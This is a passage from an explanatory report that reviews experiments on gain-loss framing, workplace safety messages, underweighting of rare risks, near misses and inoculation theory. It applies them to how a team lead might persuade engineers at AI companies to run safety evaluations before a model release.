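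No one appears to have repeated Graf-Vlachy's experiment on professional developers in 2025 or 2026. The newest human data come from 198 Penn State students, whom Chandramouli and Gernand surveyed in October 2026 for *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. The students chose between safe and risky responses to an outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before each choice, they could open up to four cards with more details. When they opened one card or none, they took the safe option in 69% of the gain-worded decisions and 49% of the loss-worded ones. When they opened all four, the figures were 67% and 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

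These results don't show that reading more protects people against framing, because the effects of wording, topic and fatigue are impossible to separate. The outbreak and the fund always came first and always in gain wording, while the storm and the wildfire came last and in loss wording, by which time students were opening fewer cards.

### From a late project to a dangerous one

All these choices were hypothetical. Developers who chose the risky option didn't have to explain a six-week delay, and Leinonen and Denny concede that their students might have acted differently with real marks at stake.

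In both deadline experiments, the two options were also equally good on average. This makes the effect of the wording easier to isolate, because arithmetic can't justify a preference, but it also means that participants lost nothing on average by following the wording. Decisions about safety tests are rarely so evenly balanced. Unlike these participants, an engineer who is sure that a test is or isn't worth six weeks has a reason to ignore the wording.

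A bigger difference concerns who bears the loss. The student loses the student's own marks, and the developer's project is the one that runs late. When an AI company skips a test, the company gains the time and the users, or people who have never heard of the product, carry much of the risk. Engineers might be more careful with other people's safety than with their own deadlines, or less careful because the harm is out of sight. Neither experiment can tell us which. (Studies of safety messages do put harm to people at stake, but their participants are mostly manual workers.)

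Neither sample was chosen for work on machine learning. The Apache developers had contributed to a few large projects, mostly in Java, and the students were learning to program. Participants in both samples decided alone between two options that someone else had written. In practice, developers can look for a third option, such as running the most important tests first, and they can argue with one another. Graf-Vlachy suggests asking one developer to think about a decision in terms of gains and another in terms of losses, then having them discuss it. That seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

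### Asking for security outright

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues changed the task itself, whereas the framing experiments changed only its wording. In studies published in 2017 and 2018, they had computer science students write the registration code for a social network, which meant storing users' passwords. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. The students who were told to store the passwords securely were more likely to attempt a secure solution.

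Ticking a box and writing working code aren't comparable measures, so these results can't show how much more effective a request is than a frame. The password studies do have the advantage that people had to build something.

Many of the students said afterwards that they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. Naiakshina's group checked this in 2019 by hiring freelance developers online for a similar job. The freelancers also generally left passwords insecure unless the client asked for security. In 2020 the group repeated the task with developers employed at German companies. These developers did better than the students and freelancers, but explicitly asking for security still made a significant difference.

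An explicit request tells the developer something new about what the client wants, so it isn't a frame. That new information is probably why it works. Most of the students who stored passwords badly were trying to make registration work and didn't see security as part of the task, so they weren't choosing speed over security. Describing security as a benefit might have reminded them of it, but they would still have had to decide whether the client wanted it.

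This suggests that a team lead who wants a particular safety test before launch should write it into the launch requirements before worrying about how to word the case for it. The requirement has to specify what would satisfy it, because some freelancers used outdated methods they believed were secure. Someone must also decide to impose the requirement. That person faces a real choice between time and safety, and the framing experiments bear more on that choice than on the work of the engineers who carry out the requirement.

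### AI agents

AI agents now do much of the coding, and some language models are more sensitive to framing than people are. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models without a reasoning step (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick). They found gaps of 27 to 79 points between gain and loss wording when the models had no extra information. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were largely insensitive to the wording of simple gambles over money.

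Reasoning doesn't always prevent framing effects, though. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found large effects in OpenAI's o3 and in Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on when the choice was set in a story about a championship game. (The team was level in one version and 15 points behind in the other, so more than the wording changed.) In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether a user should take a consequential step. Giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the advice in 32% of cases, usually from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". The negative wording made the models more cautious here, as one would expect when it describes only the risky step and not the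 alternative.

For software decisions, the best remedy so far is to have the model first state the relevant engineering practices, along with a warning against bias, which resembles the explicit request in the password studies. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested six small or inexpensive models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families on engineering dilemmas, with and without wording that invited one of eight biases. The biased wording changed about 13% of the answers. Asking the models to think step by step raised the figure to 16%. Stating the practices first, with the warning, cut it to about 6%, but about 15% of answers to the framing dilemmas still changed.

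## What gain and loss messages do in workplace safety

In the deadline experiments, software developers had to rescue a schedule. Safety campaigns in mines, factories and building sites encourage people to protect someone's health, and researchers have tested them on thousands of workers and employers. Most of these campaigns urge one safe action and vary the reason they give for it, so they use goal framing or emphasis framing and offer no gamble. A team lead who argues for six weeks of tests usually also urges one action and offers no gamble.

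### Prevention, detection and the better frame

In 1997 the psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey proposed that the better frame depends on the kind of action a health message promotes. Prevention, such as wearing sunscreen, keeps a healthy person healthy and seldom brings an unpleasant surprise. Detection, such as going for a mammogram, feels risky because the test may find a disease. Prospect theory links gains with caution and likely losses with risk-taking, so Rothman and Salovey expected gain messages to work better for prevention and loss messages for detection. The breast self-examination experiment, in which loss wording worked better, fits this idea.

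By analogy, testing an AI model for flaws it may already have is detection, and building safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, is prevention. A manager who trusted the hypothesis would argue for the tests by describing what could go wrong without them, and for the filter by describing what it protects.

The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, though. In 2007 O'Keefe and Jensen pooled 93 studies of disease prevention messages, with 21,656 participants. Gain wording was more persuasive, but the correlation between wording and persuasion was only 0.03, and the effect seemed to come mostly from messages about dental hygiene. They found no significant difference for skin cancer, safer sex or diet. Rothman, Salovey and a colleague replied in *The effectiveness of gain-framed messages for encouraging disease prevention behavior* (2007) that newer approaches still made framing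 promising.

In *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Gallagher and Updegraff (2011) separated what people do from what they think or intend, using 189 results from 94 studies. Gain messages led to more preventive behaviour than loss messages, with a correlation of 0.083, mainly for skin cancer prevention, giving up smoking and exercise. The frame made no difference to attitudes or intentions, or in studies that encouraged detecting illness.

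To see how small 0.083 is, suppose that half of all readers follow the advice and that equal numbers read each message. The correlation then equals the gap between the two groups, so about 54% of those who read the gain message act on it, against 46% of those who read the loss message. The formula for converting it to Cohen's d, the measure used earlier for risky-choice framing, is:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.166 / 0.997 = 0.17

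That is about half of the lowest average for risky-choice framing. The effect may also fade. The correlation was 0.150 when researchers measured behaviour straight after the message and 0.077 when they measured it later, but the difference wasn't significant in the more conservative analysis.

It is odd that a message would change what people do but not what they intend to do. That may be entirely because different studies measured the two outcomes, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on the behaviour result. The evidence also supports only the prevention half of the hypothesis. Most of the relevant decisions in AI development are about tests, which are a form of detection, and the pooled studies give a manager no reason to prefer either frame for detection.

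### Postcards to coal miners

The best-known workplace experiment on positive and negative messages took place in coal mines in West Virginia and Pennsylvania. Stephenson, Witte and colleagues (2005), in *Using persuasive messages to encourage voluntary hearing protection among coal miners*, randomly assigned 23 mines to positive, negative or neutral messages, or to none. They picked 50 miners from each mine and sent each of them two postcards a week apart, except in the mines assigned no messages. Safety representatives hung poster versions, for example in locker rooms and near drinking fountains.

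The miners then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how regularly they wore ear protection. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they felt manipulated into wearing it.

| Message | Ear protection after a week | Ear protection after six weeks | Felt manipulated after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5.22 | 5.30 | 1.92 |
| Neutral | 5.04 | 5.34 | 2.70 |
| Negative | 4.29 | 4.62 | 2.78 |
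| None | 4.48 | 4.73 | 2.85 |

The neutral postcards did about as well as the positive ones, so this study doesn't prove that positive safety messages work best, though people sometimes take it that way. The more striking result is that miners who received negative postcards reported no more ear protection than miners who received nothing.

The study also didn't compare gains with losses. The researchers chose the messages by asking 36 other miners how happy, glad, anxious, scared or upset each of 33 drafts made them feel. Only the picture and short phrase on the front of the card differed. The back of every card warned that up to 90% of miners suffer significant hearing loss during their careers, so miners who got a "positive" card read about the loss too. A manager could copy this by giving engineers the full list of a model's dangers in a calm tone, which differs from talking only about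 benefits.

The numbers themselves are less solid than they look. Only 28% of the miners answered the first survey, and they reported their own behaviour. Stephenson and colleagues measured ear protection only after the campaign, so they couldn't check whether some mines had better habits to begin with. They also randomised mines but analysed miners as if each had been assigned separately. Miners in one mine share the same noise, equipment and supervisors, so 14 answers from one mine (the average here) carry less information than 14 answers from 14 mines. If a tenth of the variation in ear protection lies between mines, which is only a guess, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of:

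√(1 + (14 − 1) · 0.1) = 1.52

With that correction, the gap of 0.93 points between positive and negative messages after a week has a margin of error of about 0.8, so it probably isn't due to chance. The gap of 0.74 points between positive messages and no messages has a similar margin, so it could be due to chance. The study is decent evidence that a frightening tone works less well than a cheerful one, but weak evidence that the postcards helped at all.

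One likely reason fear added nothing is that the miners were already worried. Maxfield, Meadows-Hogan and colleagues held four focus groups with Appalachian coal miners, who knew a lot about hearing loss, thought it was serious and expected to suffer from it. But obstacles in the mine and their own habits kept them from using the protection they had. Engineers who have worked on AI safety for years are probably in a similar position. If they already believe a model could be dangerous and still skip a test, a more alarming memo is unlikely to help, and the lead should find out what makes the test hard to run.

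The positive postcards' one advantage over the neutral ones was that their readers felt less manipulated after six weeks. This result comes from a single survey question, and the groups hadn't differed a week after the campaign. Miners who received no postcards felt as manipulated as those who received the negative ones, so the negative messages don't seem to have caused that feeling.

### A direct test of gains and losses

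Britton and Jex (2013), in *Encouraging Prevention and Detection Safety Behaviors*, varied gain and loss wording and tested prevention and detection separately. They recruited 408 people online who worked in production, construction, mining and other trades. Some read messages about prevention (wearing ear protection and fitting a muffler to noisy equipment), and others read about detection (taking a noise reading and having a hearing test). The gain version promised a full range of hearing without pain or ringing in the ears, the loss version warned of the opposite, and a neutral version said only that the action was important.

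The frame made no difference for prevention. For detection, contrary to the hypothesis, workers who read the gain version were more willing to take a noise reading or a hearing test than those who read the loss version, with average scores of 4.16 and 3.90.

A noise reading is more like a model evaluation than a mammogram is, because it measures a hazard in the workplace rather than in the reader's body. Still, the result is only weak support for telling engineers what they gain from testing. Britton and Jex measured intentions, attitudes and beliefs about effectiveness for both kinds of action, and the effects of the two frames clearly differed only for intentions to detect. With that many outcomes, one surprising difference can easily arise by chance. The pooled health studies found no framing effect on intentions.

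The messages may also have been too weak to test the hypothesis. Workers who read about prevention were no keener on prevention than workers who read about detection, so the messages had little effect. Britton and Jex suggest that the text was too wordy or the threat not serious enough. They also suggest that workers may see all safety behaviour, including detection, as a way of achieving something good. That would explain the result, but testing it would take another experiment.

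### Brochures to employers

The people who approve a model's release are more like employers, who decide how much to spend on protecting others, than like miners and machine operators, who decide how to protect themselves. The largest experiment on employers comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator.

OSHA funds free, confidential visits by consultants who look for hazards at small and medium-sized worksites. The visits lead to no fines, but the employer must correct any serious hazard that the consultant finds. Juras, Minzner and colleagues, in *The Effect of Marketing on Demand for OSHA’s On-site Consultation Program*, tested whether brochures could persuade more employers to ask for one. Their main sample was 97,182 worksites in hazardous industries, and they compared OSHA's existing brochure with new ones built around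 three messages:

- Fear: violations could shut the workplace down, and a consultation is a way to prevent that.
- "Safety Pays": a consultation brings financial benefits, including lower costs.
- Autonomy: the employer is competent and in control, and the choice to improve safety is the employer's own.

They sent the brochures three times, a month apart, and counted requests for six months. The mailing nearly doubled the share of worksites that asked for a visit, from 1.05% of those that received nothing to 2.01% of those that received a brochure. Most of the extra requests came from employers who hadn't used the service in the previous five years.

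The choice of message, however, made no detectable difference. The three new messages did equally well (p = 0.65), and together they did no better than the plain brochure (also p = 0.65). The format of the message (a dialogue, a list of myths and facts, or a walk through the process) and follow-up emails also made no detectable difference.

This is the strongest evidence in the workplace literature on how to argue for safety, because Juras and colleagues counted real requests in official records and had a very large sample. It also bears on the detection hypothesis, although they didn't design the study to test it. Asking for a consultation is a kind of detection, because the employer invites someone to look for problems and must then pay to fix the serious ones. If loss messages worked better for detection, the fear brochure should have drawn more requests than "Safety Pays". "Safety Pays"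 also promised that employers would avoid costs, so it wasn't purely a gain message, but the two brochures differ about as much as "our model could hurt people" and "customers will trust us more".

The trial leaves open the possibility that arguments sometimes matter. *Using Behavioral Insights to Market a Workplace Safety Program*, by Abt Global, the firm that ran the trial, suggests that the brochures succeeded because of something they shared, such as the basic information or a friendly cover letter from a senior official. It also concludes that printed or emailed brochures are the wrong medium for emotional appeals. A colleague who makes the case in person might do better. Still, many employers probably hadn't known that the service existed or had forgotten about it, and any brochure could fix that. The equivalent at an AI company would be a reminder that an internal red team (staff who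 attack a model to find its flaws) is available next week.

The marketing consultants had proposed a fourth message acknowledging the small risk that a consultation leads to trouble with the regulator, because they thought a flat denial might backfire. OSHA decided not to test that message, so the trial didn't measure whether employers respond better when the sender admits a drawback.

A threat can raise demand for safety consultations when the sender can carry it out. OSHA used to write each year to worksites with high injury rates, warning of a possible inspection and recommending a consultation. Juras and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from their earlier work that the letter raised consultation requests by about 20% over the following year. Such a letter gives employers new information about their chance of inspection, so its effect isn't evidence that frightening wording works.

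### Construction firms and energy companies

A trial in Belgium may soon show whether messages to employers change the number of accidents and not just the number of phone calls. Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge theory to reduce workplace accidents in the construction sector*, assigned 19,372 construction firms to messages about equipment that prevents falls. One message reminds employers of their legal duties, another warns of the economic and legal consequences of ignoring them, and a third does both. The firms received the messages as text or short videos in autumn 2025. The trial runs until 31 December 2026 and has no published results.

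Even good results would answer only part of this report's question, because no group received a message about the benefits of safety. If the cost warning works better than the legal reminder, that will show that employers respond to losses they hadn't thought about, but not that they respond less to gains.

The OECD's *Findings from experiments on fostering a culture of safety in Canada, Ireland* describes two experiments with people who work in and around the energy industry, though neither compared gain messages with loss messages. In one, 855 people from regulators and energy companies judged how well various safety messages would work at a typical company. They expected messages from managers and regulators to work better than messages from peers, and they rated feedback above appeals to what other workers do.

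In the other, Irish electrical contractors and gas installers predicted how they and their peers would respond to redesigned inspection forms, more personal notices and messages from different senders. Of the 64 comparisons in the tables for these predictions, four are reported as statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance alone. In one of the four, installers who worked alone said they would fix fewer faults after a personalised notice, which is the opposite of the intended effect. These predictions are therefore a poor basis for choosing a message, in energy or in AI.

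### Pamphlets that told workers about the plan

The clearest reduction in accidents came from changing who received the information. The Asociación Chilena de Seguridad, a large Chilean provider of safety services to employers, sends experts to inspect small firms. Each manager then receives a long, legalistic report with a prevention plan that the firm doesn't have to follow. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* describes an experiment with 12,761 of these firms, none with more than 50 workers.

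In the treatment group, the researchers wrote to the manager about the importance of teamwork and enclosed 20 pamphlets for the workers. The pamphlets told workers that an expert had visited and that their manager had a safety plan. They also listed the main risks at that firm and what to do about them.

Accidents per worker fell by about 15% compared with firms that received nothing. In those firms, about 5 workers in 100 had an accident each year, so the pamphlets prevented somewhat less than one accident a year for every 100 workers. The effect lasted at least 15 months, and by then accidents were also about 10% less severe. These figures include firms where nobody opened the package, so the effect on firms that used the pamphlets was probably larger.

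The same experiment tested a financial argument for safety. Some managers received an email that estimated what accidents cost their firm, others a simple summary of the prevention plan, and others a comparison with their industry. Brahm, Lafortune and Tessada (2018), in *Is workplace safety everybody’s business?*, found no clear effect of the email about costs or of the summary on its own. The comparison reduced accidents at firms doing worse than average, but the researchers could detect this only at six months. Each email went to a limited number of firms, so they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, this is a second trial in which telling employers what unsafe work costs them did no better than other messages.

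The pamphlets' effect is more certain than the reason for it. The 2018 paper treats them as information for workers, who knew more about daily hazards than their managers and could act on what they read. The later paper treats them as a push for workers and managers to collaborate. The effect was larger in firms with fewer than 20 workers, where there were enough pamphlets for everyone, which supports the idea that the workers' reading mattered. Brahm and colleagues also mention the possibility that managers find it harder to ignore a plan once the workers know about it.

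The pamphlets worked best where managers had also received one of the emails, where supervisors had few people to oversee and where workers seldom left. They also worked better in regions and industries with few competitors, perhaps because each side is more tempted to stop cooperating when competition is strong. These findings are tentative because the researchers explored many such differences after the main result. The finding about competition is also hard to apply to advanced AI, where there are few competitors but they race one another closely.

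### When the harm falls on someone else

A miner who puts in earplugs protects his own hearing, and the health studies behind the prevention–detection hypothesis mostly asked people to care for their own skin, lungs or teeth. Most of the harm from a flawed AI model, however, falls on people outside the company that released it. An engineer who reads "a dangerous flaw may reach users" isn't the one in danger. The warning may therefore provoke less defensiveness than the negative postcards might have, but it also gives the engineer less of a personal reason to act. None of these experiments varied who would get hurt.

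This also weakens the comparison between a model evaluation and a medical test. A patient with a tumour who skips a mammogram will still suffer from the tumour later. A company that skips an evaluation may never suffer from the flaw it would have found, because the harm goes unnoticed or falls on others. But if the company runs the evaluation and finds the flaw, it faces an immediate delay. Testing can therefore leave the company worse off, which is rarely true for a patient with a treatable disease. Describing the harm of a skipped test more vividly doesn't change that, unless the decision-makers care about the people who would be harmed or expect to be held responsible.

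The trials on employers come closer in this respect, since managers made the decisions and workers had the accidents. But the managers had to do very little. A consultation starts with a phone call, and the Chilean managers only had to hand out pamphlets. Asking an AI company to hold back a finished model for six weeks is a far bigger request, and reminders that work for small favours may do nothing for large ones. The choice of argument could matter more there, because people think harder about big decisions, but they'd also be more likely to check whether the argument is true.

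The Chilean pamphlet seems most worth copying. After an evaluation, an AI company could give everyone on the team a page with the evaluators' main findings and the fixes they recommended to management. Nobody has tested this at an AI company, and it might work less well there. The Chilean workers would be safer themselves if they held a manager to the plan, but a safer model mainly benefits its users and the public, who don't work at the company and wouldn't get the page.

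## Why repeated safe outcomes weaken a warning

The miners and employers in the workplace trials read a message and went back to work, where most days passed without an accident whether or not they followed the advice. Engineers who skip a safety test usually see nothing go wrong either. People who learn about a rare danger from experience treat it very differently from people who read its odds.

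### Reading the odds and discovering them

The finding that people give small probabilities too much weight comes from experiments that state the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared 50 students who read the odds with 50 who had to discover them. The second group saw two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each click showed one outcome drawn at random, and the students could click for as long as they liked before choosing a button for real money.

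In one of the six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who clicked. Across all six problems, the gap between the two groups averaged 36 percentage points.

The clickers typically drew about 15 outcomes per problem, split between the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw fewer large losses than the probability implied gambled. Of the other 13, 6 gambled (46%), which is close to the 36% of readers who did. Recent draws also predicted choices better than earlier ones, and a rare loss is seldom among the most recent.

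Barron and Erev had found a similar pattern in 2003, when people chose repeatedly and saw each result. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that unlucky samples explain the gap, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that unlucky samples are only part of the explanation. If they were all of it, a team lead could solve the problem by telling everyone the true odds.

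That doesn't always work. Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, had people choose 60 times between a "responsible" option and a "reckless" one. In one version, the responsible option paid nothing, while the reckless one won 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise. Participants saw these odds in full. The reckless option lost 0.22 points a round on average, yet they chose the responsible one only 9% of the time. (Only 15% chose it in the very first round, before any feedback, so experience wasn't the only reason. People don't always overweight a rare loss that they read about, either.)

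### Twenty releases without harm

Suppose that cutting the tests leads to serious harm in 1% of releases. The chance that a team makes 20 releases this way and sees no harm is:

0.99^20 = 0.818

So about 82% of teams would have a clean record. In the earlier example of a rare disaster, cutting the tests saved four weeks per release and a disaster lost 400. With those figures, each team with a clean record has saved 80 weeks over its 20 releases and lost none. Across all teams, the losses cancel the savings, because 20 releases bring an average of 0.2 disasters and 0.2 × 400 is also 80 weeks. But about four teams in five see only the savings, so the shortcut seems to them to have no downside.

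They should conclude very little from this. Imagine a team that starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% per release. At the lower risk, the chance of 20 clean releases is 0.999^20, or 0.980. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is really 1% should then be:

0.818 / (0.818 + 0.980) = 0.45

Twenty releases without harm have lowered it only from 50% to 45%. Even if the risk were 14% per release, about one team in twenty would still get through twenty releases without harm. These figures hold only if the risk stays the same. If each new model can do more than the last, the record of earlier models is an even poorer guide.

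The psychologist Ido Erev explains the appeal of such shortcuts by how often people regret each choice. *מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית* ("Technological systems, the probability of regret and friendly enforcement"; Erev, 2018) describes an experiment in which people could decline a gamble and receive nothing, or accept a 90% chance of winning one shekel and a 10% chance of losing ten. More than 60% declined at first, but after several rounds with feedback most chose the gamble, which loses money on average. People who gamble regret it one time in ten, while those who decline find nine times in ten that they would have won. A team that runs every test and finds nothing is in much the same position as those who decline, since it has lost four weeks and can see that the model would have been fine without the tests.

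### Warnings before and after the habit forms

A warning works better if people get it before they have experienced repeated safe outcomes. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had students choose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing $15. Some students read a warning about that risk before they started, while the others read it after 50 choices, with a note that the risk had been there all along.

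In the second half, both groups therefore knew the same odds. In an experiment that showed everyone what both buttons would have paid, students warned early chose the risky button 53% of the time in that half, and those warned late chose it 80% of the time. Barron and colleagues had to exclude the few people who saw the $15 loss, and excluding them could have distorted the comparison. They repeated the experiment with any loss held back until the end so that they could include everyone, and the figures were 46% and 71%.

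The late group had good reason to press the risky button, which paid more on average (about 11.5 cents). But the order in which people learn the same facts shouldn't change what they do. Barron and colleagues estimated that habit explained only 10% to 30% of the difference. The rest seems to come from people giving a warning less weight when it arrives after safe experience.

A shifting reference point can't be the main reason for the effect in this experiment. In prospect theory, people who are used to 13 cents see 10 cents as a loss and gamble to avoid it, but the standard versions of the theory predicted an effect several times too small. Engineers who are used to quick releases might similarly see a test period as a loss.

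Prescription data show a similar pattern. After American regulators put their strongest warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among new patients and rose by 2% among those already taking it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, for instance in how badly they needed the drug, and not every experiment on warning labels has found that earlier experience makes them less effective. Still, it takes a company almost no extra effort to explain a danger when an engineer joins a project rather than after a year of quick releases.

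An early warning can also do harm if it mentions a shortcut that nobody had thought of. *Warning* (Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings can backfire this way in experiments on risky clicks, danger zones and misinformation. When the action people were warned against rarely led to a loss, they chose it more often as they gained experience. A new engineer who reads "don't skip the overnight evaluation just because it usually passes" in a memo learns both that the evaluation can be skipped and that it usually passes.

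### Lottery tickets in factories

Factory workers often leave off ear protectors even though going without them will damage their hearing. In *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, Zohar and Erev (2006) tried to explain why workers' safety behaviour depends more on pressure and rewards from supervisors than on self-preservation. They identify three kinds of outcome that people underweight: delayed outcomes, rare or uncertain outcomes, and outcomes that affect others. The harm from an untested AI model fits all three descriptions, while the weeks saved by skipping tests are an immediate and certain benefit to the team itself.

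They recommend frequent, immediate and personally meaningful rewards for safe conduct, large enough to outweigh the benefits of unsafe conduct. Erev describes how this worked in 11 Israeli factories. Researchers first met the workers to discuss the main hazards and ask whether they wanted to try a scheme that would catch most violations. In a typical version, each worker received 100 tickets for a lottery with a very small chance of a prize. Workers lost one ticket when the supervisor saw them breaking a rule, for example by working without safety goggles.

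One ticket in a hundred for an unlikely prize is worth almost nothing, but most workers welcomed the scheme and the use of protective equipment improved. The study compared the same factories before and after the scheme began, so it can't separate the effect of the tickets from the effects of the meetings or closer supervision.

The scheme relies on a difference between planning and doing. *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* (Schurr, Rodensky and Erev, 2014) found that people underweight rare events in ongoing decisions but not when they plan ahead. Workers who would leave their goggles off on a given morning will therefore still agree, at a meeting, to a rule against it. An AI team could fix its list of required tests at the start of a project, before anyone is waiting to launch.

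Laboratory results suggest that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its size. In another version of the game by Roth and colleagues, each reckless choice always brought a fine of 1.2 points, slightly more than the usual gain of 1. Players chose responsibly 85% of the time, compared with 9% in the basic game.

Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, simulated people who learn only from the results of their past choices, and varied the chance of catching a violation. They raised the fine whenever they lowered the chance, so that the average penalty stayed the same:

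| Chance of catching a violation | Share of choices that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 10% | 54% |

On these figures, a company that rarely checks but threatens dismissal would get much less compliance than one that always notices and reacts mildly. The second company could, for example, use software that flags every skipped test and asks the engineer for a written explanation the same day. This would work less well for tests that people can run carelessly, because the software would record a careless run as done. The simulated learners also had only points at stake, whereas an engineer may think a particular test is useless and resent even a mild penalty for skipping it.

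### Whether wording survives experience

None of these experiments varied gain and loss wording, so they don't show that its effect wears off. The few experiments that have combined wording with experience disagree. Kühberger reviews three studies in which people learned about the disease problem by sampling outcomes such as "200 people saved" or "400 people die". In two of them the framing effect was in the usual direction but smaller than with written odds, and in the third it reversed. Kühberger argues that all three misrepresent the problem, which concerns a single outbreak, not a series. Mishra and colleagues varied the starting point instead of the wording. One group began with nothing and chose between gains, while the other began with the most that anyone could earn and chose between losses. The usual effect appeared whether people read the odds or learned them from experience.

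Not every one-time message fades. The effect of the Chilean pamphlets lasted more than a year, perhaps because they gave workers specific things to do. A slogan such as "safety makes a better product" includes no such instructions. Engineers can also check the slogan against each release, and if customers don't seem to notice the extra tests, it will probably become less persuasive.

### Near misses

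Near misses could correct a misleadingly clean record. Suppose that cutting the tests lets a dangerous flaw out in 10% of releases, and that luck prevents any harm nine times in ten. Harm then follows 1% of releases, as before, and 82% of teams see none in 20. But the chance that a team releases at least one dangerous flaw is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

Most teams would therefore have evidence of the danger, provided that someone noticed the flaw and understood how close it came to causing harm.

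In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes. The managers then feel safer, although the calculated risk hasn't fallen. In one experiment, all participants received the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group went on to make riskier choices. In an article on near misses, AIHA, the American association for workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that they reassure people more often than they alarm them.

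A team can reasonably take some reassurance from a safe outcome if a safeguard stopped the harm, because the team has seen that safeguard work. If the harm was avoided because an engineer happened to open the right log file, the team has learned only that its safeguards failed.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on how people interpret near misses. They found that people underestimate the danger and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

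This framing result applies to incident reports, which teams already write. A team could write "We found the flaw before it affected any users" or "The flaw passed every test, and we found it by chance an hour before launch." Both can be true of the same event, but they emphasize different facts, which makes this emphasis framing. The second is more useful because readers learn what prevented the harm. AI companies faced the same choice of wording after their incidents in 2026.

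Incident reports have two advantages for a team lead over a general case for safety. They arrive throughout the year, alongside the safe releases that would otherwise be the team's only evidence, and they can cover other teams' releases. If each release has a 1% chance of causing harm, one team has an 82% chance of seeing no harm in 20 releases. If ten teams that cut the same tests share their reports, the chance that none of them has seen any harm after 20 releases each is about 13% (0.99^200).

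No known experiment has tested differently worded incident reports on machine learning teams. Alarming wording could also lose its effect with repetition. If a lead describes every minor bug as a narrow escape, the team will hear about many escapes in which nothing bad happened and may learn to ignore them.

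## Preparing engineers for arguments against safety work

An engineer who agrees in January that six weeks of tests are worthwhile may hear in June that the tests hardly ever find anything and that customers are waiting. A run of safe releases makes such arguments more convincing. Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, is about helping a belief survive this kind of attack. ("Inoculation prompting", a method of training AI models, is something else.)

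### A weak dose of the opposing argument

McGuire thought exposing people to weakened arguments could help them build up defences against persuasion, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one. He was most concerned with what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that it's good to brush one's teeth often. Hardly anyone disputes these beliefs, so people have never had to defend them and don't know how.

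A typical inoculation message opens with a warning that someone will attack the readers' view and may change their minds. This warning, which researchers call "threat", is meant to give readers a reason to prepare. The message then states a few counterarguments and refutes them. According to *Inoculating Resolve*, an experiment on New Year resolutions that also reviews the theory, the warning gives some protection by itself and more when refutations follow. The protection also extends to arguments not in the message, which is useful to a team lead who can't predict everything engineers will hear before a launch.

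McGuire's main comparison was with a supportive message, which gives only arguments for the belief. Most appeals for safety work are like this. "Customers will trust us more" and "a dangerous flaw may reach users" differ in framing, but neither includes the arguments engineers will hear against the work.

### How much protection, and for how long

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students. The experiment used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is important. One group read essays that raised and refuted arguments against these beliefs, another read essays with only supporting arguments, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read strong attacks on both beliefs. The students rated each belief from 1 (definitely false)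 to 15 (definitely true) before and after the attacks.

| Earlier essays | Belief before the attacks | Belief after the attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterarguments with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Students who read the supportive essays had the strongest belief before the attacks, but their belief also dropped the most afterward. By the end, it was barely stronger than that of students who had read nothing. If a lead surveyed the team right after a one-sided talk on safety, the talk would look like the best method, even though its effect holds up worst against later attacks.

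The advantage of inoculation is smaller than the drops suggest, because nearly half of the one-point gap between the first two groups comes from their different starting points. After the attacks, the inoculated students were 0.54 points ahead of those who had read supportive essays. In standard deviations, that is:

d = 0.54 / 1.98 = 0.27

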